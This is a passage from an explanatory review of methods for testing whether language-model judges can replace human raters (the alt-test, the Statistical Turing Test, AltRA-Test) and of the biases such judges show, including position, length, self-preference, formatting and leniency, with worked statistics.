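Musgrave, a political scientist who wrote his criticism partly with the help of Claude, objects that neither GPT-5.5 nor the editors had access to the papers under review, so they could see which review looked more thorough but couldn't check whether its complaints were correct. He adds that the study didn't control for the tendency of AI judges to prefer AI writing. He also argues that a good reviewer picks out the few points that matter most, while a rubric rewards covering everything.

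The missing papers seem the most serious of these problems. Without them, the editors had to rely on surface features, the same weakness that is supposed to make human labels unreliable. The medical study avoided this by planting errors, so the researchers knew what was wrong with each paper. But the planted errors tested only one part of a reviewer's work, and King and Worthington were trying to measure all of it.

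### When people can't check the outputs

The same difficulty will affect more ratings as AI outputs become too long or too technical for raters to verify. Testers can still check a judge with planted errors, because they know where the errors are even if no rater could find them. But a test can include only the kinds of error that somebody thought of, so a judge may catch all of them and still miss others.

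People can also set the standard without rating every answer. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* recommends that experts list the information a good answer must contain, and that a language model search large numbers of answers for it. The experts need to write and audit those lists themselves, or they will end up approving whatever the model suggests. This approach works when people know what a good answer looks like but lack the time to read every answer. An answer would get no credit for a correct finding that no expert expected.

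*Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) proposes that people and AI check each other's reviews and leave their disagreements visible for a final decision. In a small trial on a conference submission, an AI inferred scores of 6, 8, 6 and 8 from four reviewers' written criticisms. The reviewers had given 3, 6, 6 and 8. Two of them may have scored the paper more harshly than their comments justified, or the AI may have read the comments too kindly. In the reverse check, four people read a review the AI had written and scored the paper 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the AI gave it 8 and found nothing wrong with its own review. This supports the suspicion that the AI was lenient. A trial with four reviewers proves little, but it shows how mutual checking can expose errors that an average of the scores would hide.

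All these methods are ways of finding mistakes, so using them assumes that an answer can be wrong whatever raters think of it. That is true when the question is whether a randomisation procedure is faulty, but not when it is whether a joke is offensive or whether a small benefit justifies a drug's side effects. The standard for those questions is what people value after thinking it over. A judge may predict those values better than one hurried rater does, but developers can only find that out by asking people under better conditions.

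## How is a threshold for replacement set and tested?

A developer with sound human labels still has to decide how much agreement is enough to stop collecting them. The informal answer is a round number, such as 80% raw agreement or a kappa of 0.6. Researchers often add a verbal label, usually from a 1977 scale by the statisticians Richard Landis and Gary Koch, which calls kappas of 0.21 to 0.40 fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial and anything higher almost perfect. Landis and Koch made the scale to discuss one example, neurologists' diagnoses of multiple sclerosis, and admitted that its divisions were arbitrary. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the alpha coefficient, suggested an alpha of 0.80 for firm conclusions and 0.667 for tentative ones. None of these values was meant for deciding whether a machine can replace human raters.

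A fixed threshold also doesn't account for how hard the task is. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) uses ten datasets that several people had labelled, five of them with categories. Of those five, only the dataset on sentiment in restaurant reviews had human agreement of at least 80% or a kappa above 0.6. Human raters would therefore fail both rules of thumb on the other four. When they had to name the relationship between two associated words, for example, they agreed 33% of the time.

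A developer who picks the cut-off after seeing the result can choose one the judge already meets. Even when the cut-off is chosen in advance, a judge can pass by chance. A judge whose true agreement rate is 78% will reach an 80% cut-off on a sample of 100 items more than a third of the time, and trying several prompts and keeping the best result makes a chance pass more likely.

### The Alternative Annotator Test

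Calderon and colleagues replaced the fixed number with a comparison. Their test, which they call the alt-test, checks whether the judge represents a group of annotators about as well as one of its own members does. They recommend that at least three people label 50 to 100 items. The judge labels the same items, and the test then runs as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator and treat the others' labels as the standard.
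2. On each item, work out how closely the judge matches the others, and how closely the left-out annotator does. With categories, this is the share of the others who chose the same label. With scores, it depends on the distance from theirs.
3. Find the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the annotator, and the share on which the annotator does at least as well as the judge. Ties count towards both.
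4. Test whether the judge's share is higher than the annotator's share minus a margin, ε. The margin allows the judge to be slightly worse because it is cheaper.
5. Repeat this for every annotator and correct for the number of tests.
6. Replace people with the judge if it wins against at least half of the annotators.

Suppose three people label a comment "toxic", "toxic" and "harmless", and the judge labels it "toxic". When the third person is left out, the judge matches both remaining labels and the third person matches neither, so the judge does better. When the first person is left out, the judge and that person each match one of the two remaining labels, so they tie.

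For each annotator, the researcher takes the difference d on every item. It is 1 if only the annotator does at least as well as the other, −1 if only the judge does, and 0 for a tie. The test statistic is

$$t = \frac{\bar{d} - \varepsilon}{s/\sqrt{n}}$$

Here d̄ is the mean of the differences, s is their standard deviation and n is the number of items. The judge wins if t is far enough below zero, which is below about −1.66 for 100 items at the usual 5% significance level.

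Take 100 items on which the judge is at least as good as the annotator 78 times and the annotator is at least as good as the judge 83 times. These add up to 161, so 61 items are ties. The annotator does better on 22 items and the judge on 17. The average difference is 0.05 and its standard deviation is about 0.63, which gives these results:

| Margin ε | Recommended when the annotators are | Test statistic | p-value | Does the judge win? |
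|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | Crowd workers | −0.8 | 0.21 | No |
| 0.15 | Skilled annotators, such as trained students | −1.6 | 0.06 | No |
| 0.20 | Trusted experts | −2.4 | 0.009 | Yes |

The correction for multiple tests makes winning slightly harder. Calderon and colleagues use the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which limits the expected share of false wins among all wins to 5%. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

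$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m\left(1 + \tfrac{1}{2} + \dots + \tfrac{1}{m}\right)} \times 0.05$$

where m is the number of annotators. The k smallest p-values then count as wins. With three annotators the judge needs two wins, and two p-values of 0.018 or less are enough. If the judge in the example does equally well against two of the three at a margin of 0.2, it passes.

### Choosing the margin

The verdict in the example changes when the researchers describe the annotators as experts instead of students, even though every label stays the same. Calderon and colleagues allow a larger margin for experts because experts cost more and are harder to find, so replacing them saves more. They also expect experts to be more reliable, and they advise a smaller margin when annotators agree poorly with each other.

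This reasoning gives the judge the most leeway on tasks that need an expert, where a wrong label may also do the most harm. Calderon and colleagues include the harm mistakes could cause among the reasons for choosing a margin, and they accept any value a researcher can justify. They also suggest requiring the judge to win against more than half of the annotators when the stakes are high. They arrived at their range by trying different margins on their data. Nearly every judge passed above 0.3, and nearly every judge failed below 0.05. These results show which margins can separate good judges from bad ones, but not how much worse than a person a judge can safely be.

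A margin of 0.2 is generous. With 600 items, a judge could do worse than each annotator on 25% of them, do better on 10%, tie on the rest, and still pass. Anyone who reports a pass should therefore state the margin and how they chose it, and should preferably choose it before seeing the results.

Failing the test does not prove that a judge is worse than people. In the example, the judge trails the annotator by five points, which is within the smallest recommended margin, but 100 items are too few to rule out a larger gap. With the same proportions, the judge would win at a margin of 0.1 with about 420 items, before the correction. A small sample therefore makes this test harder to pass, whereas it makes a lucky pass more likely with an informal cut-off. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* concluded that its judges could substitute for people and relied on 50 items and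 three students per task, the least that Calderon and colleagues recommend.

### Results of the Alternative Annotator Test

Calderon and colleagues tested six language models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o. On the word-relationship task, GPT-4o matched the majority label only 38% of the time, yet it won against half of the annotators and passed. On a small set of MT-Bench comparisons labelled by experts, it matched the majority 68% of the time but won against none of the annotators, even with the larger margin allowed for experts. An informal cut-off for agreement with the majority would therefore have favoured GPT-4o on MT-Bench, where it failed. The MT-Bench result may partly reflect a lack of data, since each comparison had only about two human labels.

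Verdicts also varied within a dataset. In a set of skin images, all the models tested passed the test on questions about colour, such as whether a lesion had a bluish glow, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A developer who combined these questions into one test could use a model to judge shape because it did well on colour.

The test can also reward a judge for giving the most common answer. People who scored summaries for consistency with the source gave the top score of 5 in 89% of cases. Mistral 7B, one of the weaker models, also gave mostly 5s, and it did at least as well as a person on 87% of items. The other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time and scored around 45% on this measure. Yet across all four qualities that people rated, Mistral's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the human scores. Calderon and colleagues propose giving more weight to items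 with rare labels, which would make it harder for a judge to pass this way.

They also prove that when labels are categories, a judge must always give the majority's label to get a perfect score on their test. Correctly labeling an item that most people get wrong therefore lowers a judge's score. The test is well suited to deciding whether a judge can replace an annotator, but it cannot show that a judge is better than the whole group.

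### Comparing whole panels

Another approach is to put the judge on a panel with people and see whether agreement within the panel changes. *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?* (Jiaman He, Zikang Leng and colleagues, 2025) introduced a version called the Statistical Turing Test. It replaces each annotator's labels with the judge's in turn and compares the average agreement of these mixed panels with that of the all-human panel. The judge passes only if the two are nearly equal, so it can fail by raising agreement as well as by lowering it. This makes sense if the labels are supposed to preserve the normal variation between people.

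To set the margin in this test, two separate groups of people label the same items. The margin is the difference between their alphas multiplied by a factor that the researcher chooses. If the alphas are 0.60 and 0.50 and the factor is 0.5, the margin is 0.05. This bases the margin on real differences between groups of people, but the margin is close to zero if the two groups happen to have similar alphas. The original paper recommends no value for the factor.

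Both the alt-test and the Statistical Turing Test need the same people to label every item. Large labelling projects rarely work that way. In one hate-speech dataset, 7,912 people each labelled about six of the items later used for testing. *AltRA-Test*, by a team that includes all three creators of the alt-test, removes this requirement. It needs at least three human labels per item but no record of who gave them.

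The procedure draws a random sample of items, allowing repeats, and picks three human labels for each. It calculates Krippendorff's alpha for these labels, then replaces one label per item with the judge's and calculates alpha again. In the experiments on real data, the researchers repeated this 300 times. For panels of three, the change in agreement and the margin are

$$\Delta = \alpha_{\text{mixed}} - \alpha_{\text{human}}, \qquad \varepsilon = 0.1\,(1 - \alpha_{\text{human}})$$

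The judge passes if Δ + ε is above zero in at least about 95% of the repetitions. The margin ε allows the mixed panel's alpha to be up to 0.04 lower than the human alpha when the human alpha is 0.60, but only 0.01 lower when it is 0.90. On SummEval, where the human alpha was 0.60, panels that included Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite with its default prompt averaged 0.58. That loss was within the margin, but the judge failed because the uncertainty was too large.

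The margin allows average disagreement in a panel of three to rise by 10%, which lets the judge disagree with each remaining person 15% more than the person it replaced did. This is because the judge belongs to two of the panel's three pairs, and disagreement in the third pair does not change. The calculation assumes that the judge uses each label as often as people do. The 15% figure matters because a developer who acts on a pass will usually replace all the people, not one in three.

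The researchers chose the factor of 0.1 using simulations in which they knew the correct labels and could make the judge more or less accurate than people. With 200 items, 98% of the more accurate judges passed, as did about 1% of the less accurate ones. With 100 items, 88% of the more accurate judges passed. On tasks with only two labels, 82% of the more accurate judges passed with 200 items. This matters for safety ratings, which often have just two labels, such as harmful and harmless. At equal rates of false passes, the new test passed more of the better judges than the alt-test or a one-sided version of the Statistical Turing Test.

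### Which judges pass

The researchers then tested 18 models on 20 datasets of text, images, audio and video. Not every model could process every format, so there were 201 model-dataset pairings. With a default prompt that had the model reason first, 71 of them passed. When a pairing could pass with any of up to five prompting methods, 95 did. The higher figure shows what a developer might achieve by adjusting the prompt, but trying several prompts also gives a weak judge more chances to pass by luck.

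For judges that passed with 300 items, the smallest sample that still gave a pass averaged 115 items. About 100 items are therefore often enough, though this estimate excludes judges that failed. The first validation set in *EUDAIMONIA* has 90 items, slightly below that number, and two human labels per item, one fewer than the procedure requires.

Whether a judge passed depended more on the task than on the model. All 11 text judges, including a 3-billion-parameter Llama, passed when predicting the star rating in a restaurant review. With the default prompt, no judge passed when rating how persuasive an argument was, how lonely a writer seemed, how severe hate speech was or how well a caption described an image.

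Loneliness is the most surprising failure because people agreed on it so well, with an alpha of 0.90. With the default prompt, the best panel that included a judge reached only 0.61. The three annotators may have shared conventions that the written guidelines did not convey. Consistent with that explanation, five worked examples raised the alpha of GPT-5.6 Terra's panel from 0.32 to 0.59 and that of Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 0.57 to 0.69, though both judges still failed by a wide margin. If the explanation is right, this is a formalisation gap, and comparing the judges with outsiders who read the same guidelines might not have revealed it.

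Nine of the datasets also allowed a comparison with the alt-test. The researchers used a margin of 0.1 for the alt-test and gave each judge its best prompt.

| What people rated | Human alpha | Judges tested | Passed the alt-test | Passed the AltRA-Test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety of chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | 0.20 | 11 | 9 | 4 |
| Irony | 0.20 | 11 | 0 | 9 |
| Quality of prompts | 0.37 | 11 | 5 | 8 |
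| Quality of summaries | 0.60 | 11 | 6 | 2 |
| Severity of abuse | 0.71 | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Stars in restaurant reviews | 0.72 | 11 | 11 | 11 |
| Intensity of loneliness | 0.90 | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| Quality of image captions | 0.87 | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| Quality of synthetic speech | 0.05 | 7 | 6 | 7 |

Similar numbers of judges passed the two tests, 42 and 44 out of 94, but only 68 judges had the same result on both. That is a kappa of about 0.44, which is too low for either test to replace the other by the informal standard of 0.6.

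Some of the disagreement comes from how the tests use the labels. The alt-test compares the judge with each person separately, so it is hard for the judge to win when many people each labelled only a few items, which may be why no judge passed on irony. On the summaries, Qwen 3 8B won against all three annotators in the alt-test, yet its panel's alpha was at most 0.51, compared with 0.60 for people. The alt-test counts how often the judge comes closer to the other annotators, but not by how much, so frequent small wins may have hidden some large misses. Without correct labels, nobody can tell which verdicts were right. A developer who runs both tests can justify a replacement much more easily by reporting only the favourable result.

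### What a pass is worth

One dataset, CIFAR-10H, did have correct labels. It contains small photographs that people sorted into ten categories, such as cat or truck. The average person was right 94% of the time on the 300 images in the test. The researchers tried 45 combinations of a model and a prompting method. Nine were at least as accurate as the average person, and eight of those passed. None of the other 36 passed.

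This is encouraging, but most of the bad judges were easy to recognise. For 33 of the 45 combinations, replacing one human label lowered the panel's alpha from 0.88 to 0.84 or less, a drop far larger than the margin. Only the other 12, which all used Gemini models, were close calls. The images also have objectively correct labels, so the check provides little evidence about judging safety or persuasiveness.

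A pass means least when human raters hardly agree with each other. The margin grows with human disagreement, and a judge that labels at random can pass when the human labels are nearly random too. In simulations, random judges never passed when the human alpha was above 0.1. They passed in 6% to 12% of runs when it was between 0.05 and 0.1, and in 62% to 92% when it was below 0.05. The researchers recommend using the test only when the human alpha is at least 0.2. Five of their 20 datasets fall below that level, including the one on synthetic speech, where all seven judges passed. Passes on those datasets show that using the judge would change little, but not that its labels are informative.

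A judge can also pass the test with a full group of raters but fail with some demographic groups within it. DICES-350 records the age, education, gender and race of its 123 raters. Four judges passed with the full group: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemma 3 12B. When the researchers ran the test separately within 13 demographic groups, only Gemma passed in all of them. The other three failed among the 22 Latinx raters, and GPT-5.6 Luna also failed in two other groups.

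These failures were narrow, and a judge tested 13 times is more likely to fail at least once by chance. They justify collecting more labels from the groups concerned, but are not yet firm evidence that the judges misrepresent Latinx raters. A developer who saw only the overall pass would have had no reason to check individual groups. Gemma, the only judge that passed in every group, failed the Statistical Turing Test on this dataset because it made the panel agree more than people did. Whether that is a fault depends on whether the developer wants one label per conversation or a record of how opinions differ.

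Both the alt-test and AltRA-Test cover only items like those in the sample, so rare or new cases need separate testing. For a judge that will work in several domains, Calderon and colleagues recommend testing it in each one and reporting how many it passes. They acknowledge that this becomes impractical with hundreds of domains. If a judge fails, its developer can keep some human labels and use them to correct the judge's results, without claiming that the judge can replace people.

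Neither test can detect mistakes that the judge shares with people, as *AltRA-Test* acknowledges, because agreement with people is the only evidence either uses. Judges that are more accurate than people can also fail AltRA-Test. In simulations, 9% of them failed when people tended towards a particular wrong label and the judge did not, but none failed when the judge shared that tendency.

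## Which biases remain in judges that agree well with people?

A judge that agrees well with people can still be biased enough to reverse a close ranking, because a few errors are enough if they all favour one system. Suppose people prefer chatbot A's answer to chatbot B's on 510 of 1,000 questions. If a judge picks B on 30 of those 510 because B uses headings and bullet points, and agrees with people on all the other questions, it counts 480 wins for A and ranks B first, although its raw agreement is 97%.

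A validation set of 100 comparisons would contain about three of these one-sided errors. On MT-Bench, human raters disagreed with each other on 19% of comparisons even excluding ties, so three mismatches would look like ordinary noise.

Even a perfect agreement score won't reveal a bias that people share with the AI judge. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment in which fake references and rich formatting swayed both people and AI judges.

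A validation set may also contain few cases where the bias leads to a wrong verdict. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that compare answers about images and tend to prefer the more informative one. On one benchmark, this preference was misleading in 32% of cases, so always choosing the more informative answer would have been right in about 68%. The judges' accuracy was above 65%. When the researchers balanced the set so that the preference was misleading in half the cases, accuracy fell to slightly above chance.

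### Position

Position bias is a tendency to favour an answer because of where it appears in the prompt. Zheng and colleagues described it in 2023, along with biases towards longer answers and towards the judge's own text. Researchers measure position bias by showing the judge each pair of answers in both orders. A judge without this bias should choose the first answer half the time.

Norman and colleagues measured how far each judge's rate of choosing the first answer was from one half, using the same 21 judges as in their kappa results. On MT-Bench the distance ranged from 0.002 for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 0.192 for Qwen 3 8B. Newer or larger models were not always less biased. The distance was 0.083 for GPT-5.4 and 0.125 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is from the same family as the least biased judge.

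Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were both biased by position, even though they rarely changed their verdicts between repeated runs (test–retest reliabilities of 0.988 and 0.992, respectively).

The average can also hide order effects that run in opposite directions. Let f₁ be the share of pairs on which the judge picks the first answer in both orders, and f₂ the share on which it picks the second in both. Without ties,

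$$\text{position bias} = \frac{|f_1 - f_2|}{2}, \qquad \text{flip rate} = f_1 + f_2$$

If both shares are 10%, the position bias is zero, but the verdict depends on the order of the answers for 20% of the pairs. By this formula, Qwen 3 8B's score implies a flip rate of at least 38%. That may be too high, because some published figures don't fit the formula. Llama 3.3 70B's bias of 0.057 would require a flip rate of at least 11.4%, but Norman and colleagues report 7.7%. Ties might explain the difference, since they lower the first answer's share of wins even when the judge has no preference for the second.

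*When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) also found order effects in recent judges, using LLMBar, a benchmark with pairs of answers designed to mislead judges. Swapping the order of the answers changed 32.0% of verdicts from Qwen3-1.7B, a very small model, and 11.7% to 14.7% of verdicts from four much stronger MiniMax models. Across eight judges, the more accurate ones tended to change fewer verdicts.

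The direction of position bias can change with the task. In *BayesJudge* (2026), 273 of GPT-4o-mini's 329 order-dependent verdicts on summaries favoured the second summary. In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, the same model favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.041 in Norman and colleagues' test, but on the summaries it favoured the second position 794 times and the first only once. A developer therefore can't measure a judge's position bias on one task and subtract it on another.

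The standard remedy for position bias is still to run both orders and record a tie if the verdict changes, as Zheng and colleagues did. This doubles the number of judgments. According to research cited in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), position bias is strongest on close comparisons, so those produce the most ties. Swapping the order also doesn't correct other biases, such as a preference for longer answers, because the answers themselves stay the same.

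Soumik (2026), in another paper called *Judging the Judges*, compared remedies on 400 MT-Bench pairs. Swapping alone improved agreement by 4.7 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash, and even that gain was not significant after correction for multiple tests. Combining swapping with a rubric and step-by-step reasoning raised agreement by 7.5 points for Flash and 11.5 for Claude Sonnet 4. Reasoning alone raised Claude's agreement by 7.3 points, so much of the benefit probably came from reading the answers more carefully.

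### Length

Length bias, or verbosity bias, is a preference for longer answers beyond what their content justifies. People also tend to like longer answers, but work from 2023 found a stronger preference in AI judges. In 2026, Norman and colleagues found almost no length bias in 21 judges, with a correlation between the verdict and the difference in length below 0.011 for every judge. They concluded that developers no longer need to pay much attention to length bias under standard comparison prompts, but warned that they had used only one prompt and one measure of length.

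Soumik measured length bias differently and got very different results for some of the same judges. He used 50 pairs in which one answer was about 2.8 times as long as the other but no better, so the correct verdict was a tie. The score is the share of pairs on which the judge chose the longer answer minus the share on which it chose the shorter. A second test used the same method for answers with and without markdown, the code for headings, bold text and bullet points.

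| Judge | Norman and colleagues: length correlation | Soumik: preference for longer answers | Soumik: preference for markdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.0011 | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0025 | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.0009 | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| GPT-4o | 0.0031 | −0.04 | +0.10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.0035 | −0.12 | +0.68 |

Norman and colleagues' measure could miss a real bias toward length. In ordinary answers, length goes along with other qualities, since some long answers are thorough and others ramble. If the rambling ones are worse in other ways, a judge can overrate padding and still show little correlation between length and verdict.

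The correlations are also suspiciously small. With 2,391 comparisons, sampling error is about 0.02, so even 21 judges with no length bias should have produced more scattered values. One possible cause is that each pair was judged in both orders. If a calculation records the length difference by position but the verdict by answer, the two orders cancel out and the correlation is near zero whatever the judge prefers. One passage in Soumik's paper still claims that every judge preferred shorter answers, apparently because an earlier calculation made a similar mistake and didn't track which answer was longer.

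Soumik's figures are uncertain too. With 50 pairs, the margin of error can be as large as 0.27, so Claude's apparent preference for shorter answers may be due to chance. The longer versions may also have contained useful detail. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) cites an analysis that attributes longer answers' wins mainly to the extra information they carry. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by adding the same harmless filler text to answers. The bias score was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models. Length bias therefore seems to have shrunk in strong judges but not disappeared.

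The usual remedy is a length-controlled win rate. A statistical model predicts the judge's choices from the quality of the two systems and the difference in length, and the researcher then sets that difference to zero. In simplified form,

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_A - \theta_B + \beta \Delta L)}}$$

where θ stands for each system's quality, ΔL for the length difference and β for the effect of length on the judge. If A wins 60% of comparisons, the exponent's terms in brackets add up to about 0.41. If length accounts for 0.20 of that, the corrected win rate is 55%. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* reports that this method brought an automatic ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's. It corrects a system's average but not single verdicts, and it can penalise a system whose answers are longer because they contain more.

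### The judge's own text and related models

Self-preference is hard to measure because a judge's own answer may actually be better. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared the rank each judge gave its own answer with the rank a panel of outside judges gave the same answer. Every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than the panel did. The judges also favoured answers from their own model family by about the same amount, but that calculation included each judge's ranking of its own answer, so it doesn't show that judges favour other models in their family.

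Hiding the names of the models removed only about 8% of the bias. The judges therefore seem to prefer something in the text itself. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) describes one explanation, that judges favour text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable:

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ln p_i\right)$$

Here p is the probability the judge assigns to each of the N words, or parts of words, given those before it. The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of one half, and 10 if each has a probability of one tenth. A model's own text usually has low perplexity for that model, and text from a model trained on similar data may too.

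Other studies found much smaller effects. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the Gemma judge gave its own family a win rate 3.8 points higher than other judges did. The Llama judge favored its own family by 2.6 points, while the Qwen judge rated its own family 2.8 points lower than other judges did. A difference of 3.8 points would still be enough to reverse a close ranking. *CAREBench* (2026), a test of child safety, found no strong pattern when Gemini 3.1 Pro and other leading models graded one another. However, *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (2026), which studied judges of image descriptions, found self-preference in every model it tested, though the level in GPT-4o was relatively low. The size of the effect depends on the task and the judge.

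Using a judge from another model family stops a model from grading its own text, but the judge may still be biased. Judges also favour models that behave similarly to them, according to a 2025 finding cited in *Who Judges Matters* (2026). A judge from another company may also share the first judge's bias towards length or formatting.

### Style over substance

Researchers reported in 2023 that AI judges could give more weight to style and grammar than to factual accuracy. In Soumik's tests, markdown affected four of the five judges (all but Llama 3.3 70B) more than length did. The two answers had the same content, so a judge should have called a tie.

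A preference for markdown could be reasonable if formatting makes answers easier to read, so Soumik asked two people to compare 30 of the pairs. They chose markdown 57% of the time on average. GPT-4o chose it 53% of the time, and four other judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time. Thirty pairs and two people are too few for a precise estimate, but the gap for those four judges is large, and they seem to exaggerate a preference that people hold weakly.

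Removing formatting before judging would prevent markdown from affecting scores, but wording could still affect them. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) rewrote the same scientific ideas in different styles and found that judges' scores changed with the presentation. The paper also describes an add-on that detects features of style and instructs the judge to discount them, though this helps only with the features it recognises. A developer can test whether style affects a particular judge in the same way, by rewriting answers without changing their claims.

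### Leniency

A lenient judge accepts wrong or incomplete answers more readily than it rejects good ones. In their trivia study of 2024, Thakur and colleagues modelled a judge as applying the correct standard with probability P_c and otherwise accepting the answer with probability P₊. If a share t of a chatbot's answers is correct, the judge's score for it is

$$s = P_c\,t + (1 - P_c)\,P_+$$

The estimates for Llama 3 70B were 0.87 and 0.90. With these values, the judge would give a score of 90% to a chatbot that is right 90% of the time, and 46.5% to one that is right 40% of the time. The two stay in the correct order, but leniency narrows the gap because the weaker chatbot gives more wrong answers for the judge to accept. Most of the judges in the study had a P₊ well above 0.5.

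Judges are still too lenient on harder tasks. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs written by high-school students. The judges recognised more than 96% of valid feedback but less than 25% of invalid feedback. *OSReward* (2026) tested judges that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task on a computer. Wrong acceptances outnumbered wrong rejections three to one overall, and about two to one for the strongest judges. Every judge's most common mistake was accepting an unfinished task.

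Leniency is easy to miss when the validation set contains few invalid outputs. A judge that accepts 96% of valid outputs and rejects 25% of invalid ones has 89% raw agreement if 90% of the outputs are valid. If only 60% are valid, its agreement falls to 68%, and it accepts 88% of all outputs.

Developers can correct such a rate if they know how often the judge makes each kind of error. With q as the judge's acceptance rate, a as the share of valid outputs it accepts and b as the share of invalid outputs it rejects, the true share of valid outputs is

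$$t = \frac{q + b - 1}{a + b - 1}$$

This recovers the 60% in the example. But if the developer had estimated b as 30% instead of 25%, the answer would be 68%. *Beyond Consensus* uses a more elaborate regression with a small set of human labels, and reports a maximum error of 1.2% in the estimated share. This kind of correction fixes the estimated share but doesn't show which accepted outputs are bad.

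### Examples in the judge's prompt

Developers often include a few worked examples in the judge's prompt, and these can make the judge more lenient. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B decide whether answers about short videos matched a reference answer, and varied how many of the four examples in the prompt showed an accepted answer. Since accepted answers count as correct, a more lenient judge raises the measured accuracy of the system under test.

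When the judge was shown three examples of acceptance and one of rejection, its measured accuracy on one dataset was 82.2%, 26.8 points above the average for the other example sets. On a second dataset it was 15.6 points higher. Showing one acceptance and three rejections did not cause a matching drop. The researchers suggest that the judge already tends to accept, so examples of acceptance strengthen that tendency, while examples of rejection must first overcome it.

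They also compared the judge with people, using the same 200 answers from each dataset every time. Raw agreement for the first dataset can be calculated from the error counts in its table.

| Acceptances and rejections in the examples | Judge accepts | People accept | Wrong acceptances | Wrong rejections | Raw agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 58.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 30 | 68.5% |
| 2 and 2, first set | 55.5% | 56.5% | 40 | 42 | 59.0% |
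| 2 and 2, second set | 55.0% | 56.5% | 33 | 36 | 65.5% |
| 3 and 1 | 86.0% | 56.5% | 66 | 7 | 63.5% |

Raw agreement does not reveal this bias. The judge with the most lenient examples agreed with people more often than one of the judges with balanced examples, yet it overstated accuracy by 29.5 points. The judges with balanced examples matched people's overall rate only because their many errors cancelled out.

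The evidence for the one-sided effect is limited to one small judge, tested with one skewed set in each direction. The set with three acceptances also had a different mix of questions. A separate test with only one example supports the same conclusion. Measured accuracy was 5.1 points higher on one dataset and 7.4 points higher on the other when the example was accepted than when it was rejected. A more extreme skew towards rejection might still lower scores. An easy remedy is to use equal numbers of acceptances and rejections and average the results over several sets of examples. Balanced examples do not correct the judge's individual mistakes.

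### Panels of judges

Using several judges helps if their errors differ. Yang and colleagues tested this by sampling the same judge repeatedly and taking a majority vote. They estimated the correlation between errors at 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax models and above 0.94 for the Qwen models. For k votes with error correlation ρ, the effective number of independent votes is roughly

$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

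Five votes with a correlation of 0.7 carry about as much information as 1.3 independent votes. Panels that mixed model families also did worse than they would have if their models' errors had been independent.

*The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) examined whether agreement between judges is evidence that they agree with people, using answers in Indian languages. Of the 42 judges studied, 27 were versions of three models that the researchers had trained or prompted differently. The clearest results come from five judges, including GPT-4 and Grok 4, on 1,182 answers that three people had each rated. The table shows average correlations between pairs of raters.

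| Rubric | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people | Judge–person correlation as a share of person–person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 | 88% |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 | 58% |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 | 66% |

The task quality rubric covered requirements that a rater could check. The researchers classed the other two rubrics as subjective, which is debatable for hallucinations, since some are plain factual errors. On those two rubrics, the judges agreed with each other about as well as people agreed with each other, but they agreed much less with people. The judges seem to share a standard that differs from the human one.

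The same figures give a rough estimate of how far a panel can go. Averaging over many judges and many people removes their individual noise, and the correlation between the two averages approaches

$$r^* = \frac{r_{\text{judge–person}}}{\sqrt{r_{\text{judge–judge}} \times r_{\text{person–person}}}}$$

The limits are 0.83 for task quality, 0.67 for hallucinations and 0.58 for linguistic acceptability. Adding more judges of the same kind can't raise them.

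Panels still improved on single judges. Mukherjee and colleagues compared panels of different sizes with a person, scoring both against the average of two other people. The correlations given here are converted from the angles in the paper. For linguistic acceptability, the correlation rose from 0.25 for one judge to 0.38 for five, compared with 0.43 for the person. For hallucinations, it rose from 0.29 to 0.41, compared with 0.44 for the person. The researchers project that no number of these judges would match one person on either rubric. For hallucinations, however, the projected limit is 0.43, which is too close to the person's score for results from five judges to settle the question. For task quality, two judges were enough to beat the person.

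On a second benchmark, about medical advice, judges choosing between answers had an average kappa of 0.445 with each other but only 0.128 with people. The human labels came from a merged pool, so nobody can tell how well those people agreed with each other, and noisy labels may explain part of the gap.

A panel reduces a bias when its members lean in different directions. Averaging the scores of Soumik's five judges gives a length bias of 0.18, because two of them leaned slightly towards shorter answers. The average preference for markdown is still 0.53, because all five preferred it. GPT-4o alone scored 0.10 on that test, so adding the other four judges would have made the bias worse.

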